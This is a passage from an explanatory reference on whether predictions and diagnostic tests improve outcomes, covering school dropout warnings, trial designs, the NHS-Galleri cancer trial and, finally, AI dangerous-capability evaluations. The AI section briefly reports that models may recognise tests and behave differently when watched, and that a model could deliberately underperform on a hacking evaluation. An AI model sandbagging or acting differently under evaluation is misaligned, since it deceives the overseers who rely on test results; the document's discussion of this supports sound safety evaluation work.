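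To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students whose scores were just above or just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students were almost alike, but the department advised schools to attend to the high-risk ones first. If the label led to useful help, students just on the high-risk side of the cut-off should have graduated more often than those just on the other side. The label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6.

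A gain of five points would be worth having, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. So although nobody could be confident after nearly a decade that the warnings had worked, the study does not show that they failed. The method could also have missed a benefit. If counsellors looked at the scores as well as the labels, they may have given the same help to students on both sides of the cut-off, and the comparison would then show no difference even if all of them gained.

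It is unclear how schools responded to the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on them and did not systematically record what schools did. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year. One school might have offered a high-risk student tutoring while another did nothing.

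Randomised trials of similar systems are not much more encouraging. In 2014, the US Department of Education ran a one-year trial in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 students. Perdomo and colleagues report a small fall in chronic absence and no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes the same trial more favourably, reporting that students also failed fewer courses. Neither reports an effect on graduation.

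Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They built one model from all the available information and another from only school and district facts, such as school size and local income. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% of the full model's group and 68% of the simpler model's group graduated on time. If help raised the chance of graduating by five percentage points for any student not already almost certain to graduate, giving it to either group would produce the same number of extra graduates.

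Most of the argument depends on that "if". A dropout score is a prognostic marker, and nobody has shown which students benefit most from help. Those at highest risk might, but the students whom the simpler model selected had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they may respond better because they are closer to graduating. However, the simpler model overlooks struggling students in good schools, which is a serious drawback.

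Targeting whole schools would at least widen the range of responses, because schools cannot provide smaller classes or better buildings to one student at a time. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this made targeting schools a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding interventions that reliably change students' lives, not identifying who needs help. They warn that the case for targeting schools depends on how segregated Wisconsin is and may not hold in a place like New York City.

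### Accurate predictions that do harm

A useless response wastes effort, but acting on an accurate prediction can also make people worse off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A hospital offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it best.

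In a hypothetical example with 100 patients of each type, radiotherapy does not prolong life for those with slow-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Using the model has caused 20 extra deaths within six months, yet the model now looks more accurate. In pairs made up of one patient who survived and one who died, the model would have given the survivor the better forecast 60% of the time before the change, counting ties as half. After the change, the figure is 71%. A hospital that monitored only this figure would think the model was a success.

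Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They prove that it can arise even in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both types of patient, and doctors reserve it for those with a good forecast, the model never gets worse at separating survivors from non-survivors. This holds whether doctors used to treat everyone, so that the new policy harms the patients who lose treatment, or no one, so that it helps the patients who gain it. Checking that the model still separates the two groups as well as before therefore doesn't show whether the policy harmed or helped patients.

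When doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, fewer of those patients have the bad outcome, so the model's forecasts look less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues make the same point about Wisconsin, where a high-risk label should be a "self-negating" prophecy. An early study of the Wisconsin system estimated that it would rank a graduate above a dropout 86% of the time, but in practice it did so 80% of the time. The drop could mean that the warnings helped some students graduate, or that the first estimate was too optimistic.

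Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks match the actual ones, both before and after doctors start using it has either not changed anyone's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would have exposed the problem, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But a hospital might just as easily conclude that the model was out of date and retrain it on the new outcomes. The new version would predict 20% survival, which would be correct as long as those patients went without treatment.

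These proofs cover only simple cases, and van Amsterdam and colleagues do not document a real case in which using a model led to deaths in this way. But the conditions that could lead to such deaths are common. Doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The survival forecasts in SUPPORT would have carried the same risk if doctors had acted on them. When doctors turn off a patient's ventilator because a model predicted that she was unlikely to survive, her death makes the forecast look correct, and nobody finds out whether she would have lived.

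American and European regulators recommend monitoring medical AI after release, but van Amsterdam and colleagues think this guidance focuses too much on predictive performance. They would prefer developers to build models that predict what will happen to each patient with and without the treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would have shown that the patients with the worst outlook had the most to gain. Building one requires either large randomised trials with detailed information about each patient or observational data in which researchers have measured everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

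## How to find out whether a whole chain works

The most direct way to find out whether a test helps people is a test-treatment trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to different testing strategies, let treatment follow from the results, and compare their health. PREDICT-1, the trial of a gene test before abacavir, worked this way. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes three main designs. The choice of design matters most when a trial finds no benefit, because some designs give researchers a much better idea of why.

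### Randomising people to tests

The simplest design has two groups. One trial randomly assigned 126 outpatients who had trouble swallowing, which put them at risk of inhaling food and getting pneumonia, to either a barium X-ray or an examination with a flexible viewing tube. Doctors used the result to decide whether to change the patient's diet and behaviour or insert a feeding tube into the stomach. The researchers then compared how many people in each group got pneumonia.

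Such a trial can give doctors a fixed algorithm for choosing treatment from the test result, or let them take the result into account as they see fit. With an algorithm, the trial measures what the test can achieve when doctors follow it, rather than what it achieves in their usual practice, which may be less.

If the two groups do equally well, the tests may be about equally accurate, doctors may have used the results badly, or the treatments may not work. The outcomes alone do not show which explanation is right, because nobody had both tests and so nobody knows which patients would have had a different result on the other one. Records of what doctors did can help, as they did in the Australian PET trial. An advantage of the two-group design is that it includes everything about a test that might affect patients, such as its speed, discomfort and any relief it brings.

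### Randomising people whose tests disagree

Most patients would get the same result from either test and therefore the same treatment, so the second design gives everyone both tests and randomises only the people whose results differ. The FOAM study, which planned to enrol 1,163 women with fertility problems, used this design to compare an X-ray using contrast fluid with an ultrasound scan using foam for checking whether the fallopian tubes are open. When a woman's results disagreed, the researchers randomly chose which one her doctors would follow. Depending on that result, the doctors either looked at her tubes through keyhole surgery or based her care on a formula that predicts the chance of pregnancy. The researchers compared pregnancies over the next 12 months.

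For patients whom only the new test flags, this is a randomised trial of the treatment. If doctors kept to the assignment and these patients do no better when doctors follow the new test, the reason cannot be that doctors ignored the result. Either most of these patients do not have the condition, or treating it does not help them. A definitive test or longer follow-up might show which.

An average over everyone whose tests disagree can be misleading. Suppose treatment helps all of these people equally, and each test alone flags the same number of them. Following the new test then helps the people only it flags and harms the people only it clears, by leaving them untreated, so the average shows no effect. Hot and colleagues point out that researchers can analyse the two kinds of disagreement separately. It may be wise to believe the new test when it overturns a positive result but not a negative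 one.

This design works only if patients can have both tests and neither test affects the other. It also cannot detect any benefit or harm from the procedures themselves, since everyone undergoes both. This matters in fertility research, where the contrast fluid may itself make pregnancy more likely. Doctors who know that a patient's results conflict may also treat her differently from an ordinary patient.

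### Revealing results at random

In the third design, every patient has both tests, but the researchers reveal only one result, chosen at random. They can compare the two groups, as in the simplest design. They can also use the hidden results to find the patients whose tests disagreed, and compare only those. The doctors don't know who these patients are during treatment, so they have no reason to treat them unusually.

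Researchers can learn more from a null result in this design than in the others. If few patients had conflicting results, the new test added little. If many did but received the same care whichever result their doctors saw, the doctors were not using the results. If their care differed but their health did not, either the treatment failed or the wrong people received it. As in the second design, researchers cannot measure the effects of the test procedures themselves.

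Another version evaluates a single test, and doctors learn only some patients' results. Patients whose results are hidden all get the standard treatment, so researchers can see how well the test predicts outcomes when it does not affect care. The CA125 trial used a similar idea, which let researchers judge the warning and the early treatment separately, but it randomised only women whose CA125 levels had already risen.

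### What 140 trials found

*Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes* (Siontis et al., 2014) covers 140 trials containing 153 comparisons. Patients did significantly better with the new testing strategy in 28 comparisons, or 18%. If no test had made a difference, chance would have produced a significant improvement in only about 2.5% of comparisons, so some of the tests probably helped.

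Results at the earlier steps in the chain were little help in predicting which new tests improved patients' health. A new test's effect on patients' health did not correlate significantly with its effect on how many further tests they had (r = 0.05), its effect on how much treatment they received (r = 0.18), or its accuracy (r = −0.24).

The finding about accuracy is much weaker than it looks, because a correlation of −0.24 with a P value of 0.51 implies only about ten comparisons. With so few, the true correlation could be strongly negative or moderately positive. The researchers also measured the new test's accuracy rather than its improvement over the old test's, and patients can gain only from the improvement.

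Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks (2015), in *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing*, reply that the review wrongly assumed that tests affect health only through accuracy. A test can also help by being safer or faster, or by changing what doctors and patients believe. In one of the review's example trials, emergency doctors examined injured patients with a portable ultrasound machine. Patients who needed surgery reached it after an average of 57 minutes instead of 166, and fewer patients had serious complications. Patients examined with ultrasound also had fewer CT scans, but Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks think the better outcomes came from speed and had nothing to do with the scans.

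They also object to counting tests and treatments. A more accurate test may lead doctors to treat different people without treating more of them, and a poor test may lead to more testing because doctors don't trust it. So if these counts don't correlate with patients' health, that doesn't show that better decisions fail to help. This is a good objection to the review's method, but not a reason to go back to judging tests by accuracy. If a test can help through its speed, accuracy is an even poorer measure of its value.

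They also object that many of the trials were too small. The 49 trials that evaluated tests for diagnosis had a median of 372 patients, fewer than is typical in trials of treatments. A small trial can easily miss a real benefit, so the other 82% of comparisons do not show that the tests were useless.

Many of these trials have other weaknesses. In *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* (2017), Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues judged 101 of the 103 trials they examined, all published between 2004 and 2007, to be at risk of bias. Only 5% kept patients from knowing which test had guided their care, and only 4% kept clinicians from knowing. This is partly unavoidable because doctors have to read and explain the results. But the test can often be hidden from the people who assess patients' health, and only 21% of trials did this. A quarter of the trials left more than 10% of their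 patients out of the main analysis.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 20% of patients have a disease and a new test raises sensitivity from 60% to 80%. The new test finds every case the old one finds and produces no extra false positives. Switching tests then changes the care of only four patients in every 100. The other 96 do equally well with either test, so including them in a comparison of the tests dilutes any benefit to the four.

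*Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* (Elzner, Pepić and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for calculating how this affects the number of patients a trial needs. A trial needs about 780 patients, half in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 58% and 48%. Suppose treatment makes this ten-point difference for the people whose care changes.

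| Design | Difference to detect | Patients randomised | Patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise only those whose tests disagree | 10 points | 780 | 19,500 |
| Randomise everyone to one test or the other | 0.4 points | About 490,000 | About 490,000 |

In the first design, researchers have to test 25 people to find each one they can randomise. In the second, they randomise everyone, but the average difference between the groups is only 0.4 points (4% of ten). The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so a difference 25 times smaller requires 625 times as many patients (1/0.04²).

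Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks use the same 4% but say that trials comparing tests must be 25 times larger. That figure is correct for the number of people tested in the first design but far too low for the ordinary two-group trials in the review, so their case that these trials were too small is stronger than they claimed. In a trial of 372 patients, about 186 would have the new test, and it would change the care of about seven of them.

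These figures assume that doctors always follow the results and that outcomes vary about as much in the whole group as in the four people whose care changes. They also assume that the tests disagree in only one direction. If each test missed cases independently, the new test would miss some that the old one found, and following it would harm some of the people randomised. Researchers would then have to test about 43,000 people in the first design instead of 19,500.

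Some trials can be smaller. If a test speeds up treatment for nearly everyone, its effect is diluted very little. PREDICT-1 could be far smaller because avoiding abacavir makes a very large difference to carriers. But evaluating a slightly more sensitive test for a disease with a moderately effective treatment may require a trial that is too expensive to run.

### Linking separate studies

Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks recommend linked evidence as an alternative. Researchers take the test's accuracy from one study, its effect on doctors' decisions from another and the treatment's effect from a third, and combine them in a model. The calculation for 10,000 people earlier in this reference is an example with invented numbers. The model can also include the other ways a test affects patients, if there is evidence about them.

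Evidence about doctors' decisions often comes from before-after studies, in which doctors write down a treatment plan, see the test result and write down a new plan. In a US registry of PET scans for cancer, the scan changed the decision about whether to treat in more than a third of patients. Staub and colleagues warn that doctors may be careless about the first plan because they know they can revise it, and that they don't always carry out the second. Randomising patients and recording their actual treatment avoids both problems, but it doesn't show that the new treatment was better for them.

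The weakest link is usually between the test and the treatment trials. Those trials enrolled patients detected by older tests, and the additional cases that a more sensitive test finds may be different. Staub and colleagues say that researchers can apply the old results only if the additional cases are at high enough risk to need treatment and the treatment reduces their risk by a similar proportion.

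Suppose that a treatment prevents a quarter of deaths from a disease but kills one in 100 people who receive it. Among 100 patients found by the old test, 40 would die without treatment, so treatment saves ten and kills one. Among 200 milder cases that only the new test finds, four would die without treatment, so treatment saves one and kills two. Treating the new cases does more harm than good, even though every diagnosis is correct and the treatment still prevents a quarter of deaths from the disease.

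Breast MRI has this problem because the evidence that larger operations help comes from women whose disease was visible by other means. Staub and colleagues suggest checking whether women with positive MRI results have a higher risk of recurrence than those with negative results, and whether larger operations are similarly helpful whatever the extent of the cancer. If doubt remains, they recommend a randomised trial of treatment in the uncertain group. This avoids most of the dilution because it leaves out people whose care the new test would not change.

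In 2006, Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes explained when accuracy studies alone are enough to judge a new test. If the new test is about as sensitive as the old one but safer or more specific, doctors do not need to wait for a trial. The new test finds much the same cases, so the existing treatment trials still apply, and the advantage is fewer injuries from testing or less unnecessary treatment. If the new test is more sensitive, accuracy studies are enough only when the extra cases are the same kind the old test finds or when treatment works about equally well across the range of disease. Otherwise, researchers have to test the treatment on the extra cases.

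These conditions assume that treating the cases found by the old test does some good. If the treatment is useless, a safer test is an improvement only because it is safer. The harm of false negatives is also easy to overlook. During surgery, a quick blood-clotting test can spare patients unnecessary plasma transfusions. Staub and colleagues expect the clotting problems it misses to do little harm, because doctors would still give plasma to a patient who was visibly bleeding abnormally. Researchers nevertheless started a trial to check this.

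### NHS-Galleri

Galleri is a blood test for more than 50 types of cancer. It looks for chemical changes in DNA that tumours shed into the blood and predicts which organ the cancer is in. Most of these cancers have no screening programme, so no treatment trial has enrolled people whose disease was found this way. The NHS-Galleri trial recruited about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England and took blood from them once a year for three years. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* explains that half had their blood tested while the other half had theirs stored. Both groups continued with the usual NHS screening.

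The main aim was to reduce stage III and stage IV diagnoses of 12 types of cancer, including lung, pancreatic and ovarian. At stage III, a cancer has grown into nearby tissue, and at stage IV it has spread to distant organs. *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that the researchers hoped for a 20% reduction. Two doctors from the University of Athens give the actual counts in Politis' *Καρκίνος*, and several other figures below come from The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026).

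| Diagnoses | Test group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Stage III or IV, 12 cancers | 706 against 688 (3% more) |
| Stage IV, 12 cancers | 14% fewer |
| Stage I or II | 16% more |
| All cancers | 3,637 against 3,400 (7% more) |
| Cancers found by screening | 1,173 against 290 |
| Cancers found in an emergency | 20% fewer |

A rough calculation from the counts in the first row gives a 95% confidence interval from about 8% fewer late-stage cancers to 14% more. The trial therefore rules out the 20% reduction the researchers hoped for, at least over this period, but not a small reduction. Levin-Scherz reports that the overall fall in stage IV cancers was not statistically significant either. According to the NHS-Galleri website, that fall grew with each round of testing, from 9% in the first year to 22% and then 26%.

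The trial's result can't be blamed on the response alone, because the test itself was imperfect. Gibbs (2026) reports in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* that only about a third of people with cancer tested positive, although fewer than 0.5% of people without it did. About half of those who tested positive turned out to have cancer. Any benefit was also heavily diluted. Screening found about 880 more cancers in the test group than in the control group, so an early diagnosis through the test can have changed the care of only a little over 1% of the people tested.

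GRAIL (2026), the company that makes the test and paid for the trial, attributes the result to a rise in stage III diagnoses. It says that some cancers that would have reached stage IV were caught at stage III, while others were found at stage III in the test group before anyone had noticed the equivalent cancers in the control group. Researchers can check the second part with longer follow-up. The test group has had 237 more cancer diagnoses so far. If these cancers were found early, the control group's total should gradually catch up. If the gap never closes, the test is probably finding some cancers that would never have caused trouble (overdiagnosis). The researchers plan to repeat the analysis with another 12 months of data.

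### Late-stage cancers as a stand-in for deaths

The trial counted late-stage diagnoses rather than deaths because measuring deaths would take at least a decade, according to McGill University, and the test might be obsolete by then. Stage is therefore a surrogate, an outcome that researchers measure in place of the one they care about.

In Pulse Today's *Blood test to detect 50 types of cancer*, Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research warns that a shift towards earlier stages may be an unreliable surrogate because it can reflect overdiagnosis. This is a good reason to distrust the 16% rise in early-stage cancers, but it applies less to a fall in the number of stage IV cancers, since finding harmless tumours adds early cases without removing late ones. Houlston also says that when a trial misses its main goal, favourable secondary findings justify more research but don't prove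 benefit.

Even a real fall in stage IV diagnoses might not mean fewer deaths. A tumour found at stage III may already have spread too little for a scan to show, and the patient may die when she would have died anyway, having known about the disease for longer. Fewer late diagnoses lead to fewer deaths only if treatment works about as well for the patients diagnosed earlier as for others at the same stage. Linked evidence relies on the same uncertain assumption. Earlier treatment did not prolong life for the women whose CA125 had risen, though for many cancers treatment is much more likely to succeed before the disease has spread.

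The surrogate can also hide a benefit. When screening finds a cancer at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV, the combined count of stage III and IV cancers stays the same, even if the patient is cured as a result. Charles Swanton, one of the trial's chief investigators, says many cancers have "a real gulf in outlook" between stage IV and earlier stages. If so, the trial's main measure may have been a poor choice, but changing it after seeing the results would make it too easy to find a success.

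*Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, published while the trial was still running, used English cancer records to model what three annual rounds of screening might achieve. The estimated fall in late-stage cancers over three years ranged from 6% to 23%, while the estimated fall in cancer deaths over five years ranged from 6% to 9%. On these estimates, a large fall in late-stage diagnoses might not prevent many more deaths than a small one. The 3% rise observed in the trial is outside the model's range, though the uncertainty around it just reaches the lower end.

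Experts have drawn different conclusions from the evidence. Levin-Scherz quotes an editorial, published with the main results, whose answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was an "unambiguous 'no.'" In September 2026, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 10 to 0 that the test was safe, 6 to 4 that it was effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports these votes and notes that the agency does not have to follow the advice. The editorial and the panel addressed different questions, since a regulator can approve a test for sale without recommending that a health service offer it to everyone.

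The researchers plan to study deaths in a few years, but Levin-Scherz says the trial was too small to detect a difference in mortality. Testing the control group's stored blood might help, because it would identify the people who would have had a positive result. Researchers could then compare their deaths with those of people who tested positive in the other group. This would be close to revealing results at random, and it would remove most of the dilution by leaving out people with negative results, who make up the great majority of both groups.

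## The argument applied to AI evaluations

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers train AI models that can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help a criminal break into a hospital's network or a terrorist make a biological weapon. These abilities emerge from training rather than being built in one at a time, so a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm.

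*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Testers work out how the model could contribute to harm, design proxy tasks that are safer stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to complete them. If the model can, the developer acts, for example by holding back the release until it has dealt with the risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) draws on one such test, which measures hacking ability with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

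Many developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise to take further measures. These promises are often if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer will strengthen its security, restrict the model's deployment and monitor its use in real time. An if-then commitment is a linking rule, like a hospital's policy of stopping antibiotics after a negative culture.

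Most of the promised responses are safeguards, or measures to stop a model from causing or enabling harm. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, limit who has access, or ban accounts. Some thresholds require more than safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at its "High" level, but at its "Critical" level the company must also halt further development until the safeguards meet a stricter standard.

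Developers disagree on where the thresholds lie. Anterola and colleagues compared developers' thresholds for hacking and found that OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for hacking.

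### From patients to models

The table matches each part of the test-treatment chain for pneumonia with its counterpart in AI.

| Part of the chain | In medicine | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A lung infection | An ability that would help someone cause serious harm |
| Test | Growing bacteria from a sample | Getting the model to attempt proxy tasks |
| Result | Which bacteria grew | Which tasks the model completed, and how often |
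| Diagnosis | The culture, fever and X-ray together point to pneumonia | The evaluations and other evidence together suggest that the model has crossed a threshold |
| Linking rule | A policy on which drugs to give after each result | An if-then commitment |
| Response | A new drug, or stopping the old one | A safeguard, a limited release or no release |
| Harm of an unnecessary response | Side effects | Refusals of legitimate requests, or delay to a useful model |
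| Outcome | The patient recovers | Fewer people come to harm |

Diagnosis is a separate step in AI too. In *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), the testing organisation METR warns against letting the randomised trial it discusses replace other safety testing, partly because the trial directly covered only one way AI could lead to harm.

A high score on a dangerous task also doesn't show how much harm will follow. *FUSE* (2026), a method for testing language models, separately measures what a model knows about hazardous subjects, how well it keeps refusing under pressure, and how harmful its answers are when it doesn't refuse. A knowledgeable model may refuse to help, so testing only its knowledge overstates the risk. Measuring only refusals understates it, because a model that refuses almost every request may still give usable instructions when it does answer.

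*Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends testing each model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them shows how much harm to expect if they fail, while the other test checks whether they work, much as a doctor checks whether a drug is working.

### Where the comparison fails

When testers misjudge a widely used model, the mistake affects everybody whom any of its millions of users could hurt, whereas a laboratory's misreading of a patient's culture mainly affects that patient. There are also too few leading models for a trial like PREDICT-1, which would require evaluating a random half of two thousand models. Researchers could, however, randomly assign user accounts to different safeguards.

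A correct result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases it. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through an online service and lower if only vetted customers can. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that a system tested with restricted access may be riskier once somebody connects it to more powerful tools.

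Developers also test their own products, often with internal tests that outsiders cannot check. A developer that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay a release, so it has a reason not to test thoroughly. OpenAI announced that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises the company for not explaining how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed it. GRAIL also had a conflict of interest when it paid for the trial of its own cancer test, but that trial had a stated main goal, and everyone could see that the trial did not meet it.

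Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, but people who misuse models adapt to safeguards deliberately. If one model refuses a hacker's request, the hacker can try a cleverer request or another model. Testers therefore have to be at least as good as attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart show how far short testers can fall. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several.

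Finally, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which bacteria in a laboratory culture can't do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are increasingly likely to identify some tasks as evaluations and to behave differently in them than in ordinary use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that this leaves evaluators trying to work out how a model would behave when nobody is watching. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model could deliberately do badly on a hacking test, so that its developer adopts weaker security than it needs.

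Most of these differences make AI evaluations less accurate or harder to interpret. They are good reasons to improve the tests, but they do not weaken the case for an effective response.

### The argument for AI

With AI in place of medicine, the argument becomes:

1. Measuring a model's dangerous abilities does not make the model less dangerous.
2. So an evaluation result reduces harm only if somebody acts differently because of it.
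3. The new action must lead to less harm than what people would otherwise have done.

Therefore, even a perfectly accurate evaluation prevents no harm without an effective response.

In medicine, the main exception was lasting relief, as when a woman learns that she does not carry the Huntington's variant. AI evaluations offer little comparable relief, because they are meant to prevent harm rather than worry and because a good result is weak grounds for comfort. Barnett and Thiergart argue that an evaluation can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since better tools or further training might bring the ability out.

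People who work on AI safety have made similar arguments. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed that a good evaluation should test an ability that is clearly worrying and can be measured rigorously, be informative over a wide range of ability, and motivate a useful response. He thought that designers who do not know what action a test should lead to would often do better to work that out first. He also expected demonstrations and the release of new models to prompt more action than evaluations would.

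Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts to review them. The ten assumptions they list include three about existing models: that the testers have considered every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the proxy task also cannot do the dangerous one, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They think regulation should require a developer to halt development if it cannot justify its assumptions or if the evaluations reveal an unacceptable danger.

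All ten assumptions are about whether the evaluation will give the right warning in time, and none covers whether a safeguard will work. This omission matters less if the response is to halt development, because a model that nobody finishes training can't help anyone build a weapon. But most if-then commitments lead to safeguards. A developer that relies on such a commitment should also have to justify assuming that it will act on the result, that the safeguard will stop much of the misuse, and that the misuse won't move to another model.

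UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union agrees that evaluators should specify the purpose of an evaluation in advance. That purpose can be just to gather evidence about what a model can do, so the agreement does not require evaluators to plan a response to any result.

Sienicki and Sienicki come closer to the full argument. They write that the practical value of dangerous-capability evaluations depends on whether the findings inform deployment decisions, and that other priorities may override an accurate result. But they leave out the last step, which is whether the chosen safeguard works. A decision can follow an evaluation's findings and still rely on an ineffective safeguard.

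### Five hundred units of harm

Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm done by each success. To find the harm that AI adds, they subtract the harm that would have happened without it. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year, and each success does one unit of harm. If 5% would succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it, then AI adds 500 units of harm a year.

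Suppose that several models together could add these 500 units. Evaluations flag the models responsible for 90% of the harm, and developers act on 80% of what the evaluations flag. The safeguards stop 30% of the harm from the models they protect. A quarter of the harm they stop is displaced, meaning that it happens through another model or tool instead. The harm averted is

500 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 81

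The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Harm averted |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Evaluations flag every dangerous model | 90 |
| Developers act on every flagged model | 101 |
| No displacement | 108 |
| Safeguards stop 60% instead of 30% | 162 |
| Safeguards stop nothing | 0 |

Perfecting the evaluations would avert only nine more units of harm, while doubling the effect of the safeguards would avert another 81. These gains depend on the starting numbers. If the evaluations flagged only 10% of the harm, perfecting them would avert far more harm than doubling the effect of the safeguards. As with the 10,000 patients, the calculation leaves out what each improvement would cost.

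If a single model could add all 500 units, the average number averted would be the same, but there would be a 72% chance of averting 112.5 units and a 28% chance of averting none because the evaluation missed the danger or the developer failed to act. A developer with one leading model can't rely on errors averaging out, as a hospital with many patients usually can.

Nobody knows the real numbers. Anterola and colleagues call their values for hacking illustrative, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to set even a rough threshold.

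### Safeguards without a test

The rule that a free and harmless treatment needs no test applies to safeguards too. If a filter costs almost nothing and rarely blocks legitimate work, developers should put it on every model without waiting for an evaluation.

In the example, a rule that every model must have the safeguards would avert 112.5 units if all developers followed it. If they followed it for models that account for only 80% of the potential harm, it would avert 90, the same as a perfect evaluation. The imperfect evaluation averts nine units fewer because it misses some dangerous models. Testing first is therefore better only if the savings from avoiding unnecessary safeguards, minus the cost of the tests, are worth more than nine units. A universal rule might also reduce displacement, since misusers would have fewer unprotected models to turn to.

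Universal safeguards also avoid some problems with the tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses an example in which the controls check the code an AI system produces. They do not depend on measuring the system's ability, since it might deliberately underperform. Physical protections also work however capable the system is.

But many safeguards have significant downsides. A strict biology filter can block a vaccine researcher, and keeping a harmless model off the market deprives people of its benefits. These harms raise the treatment threshold. Suppose a light filter does one unit of harm on a safe model and 30 units of net good on a dangerous one. It is worth using whenever the chance of danger is above 1/31, or about 3%. Suppose also that withholding a safe model does 50 units of harm, and withholding a dangerous one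 does 100 units of net good beyond what the filter achieves. The threshold for withholding is then 50/150, or about 33%.

If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, it should already be using the filter. An evaluation that raises this estimate to 50% does not change that decision, but it means that the developer should withhold the model. Evaluations are therefore most useful for deciding on expensive responses.

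The thresholds also explain why a developer should sometimes respond without a clear test result. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that their new models had crossed a capability threshold. This makes sense whenever the remaining chance that a model is dangerous is above the threshold for using that safeguard. Developers still need to test universal safeguards, because a filter that doesn't work is useless even if it is free.

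### Longer chains

Supporters of evaluations can object that the argument is too narrow because, even if a developer ignores a result, the evaluation may inform governments, deter careless development, help researchers build better safeguards, or warn of what later models will do. The argument still applies to benefits that depend on someone else's response, though the chain is longer, and only benefits that require no response are exceptions to it.

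Governments are the clearest case of a longer chain, because an official who reads a worrying result still has to persuade others to pass a rule, and the rule has to work. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can give people in policy debates shared evidence and help build support for safety requirements. Governments are also becoming more involved in testing. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to test leading models.

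In the example, a law requiring every developer to act on evaluations, so that misusers could not switch to another developer, would avert 135 units instead of 81. If publishing a result had a one in ten chance of bringing about such a law, it would avert an extra 5.4 units on average. The extra steps make the benefit less likely, but a law could achieve what no single developer can.

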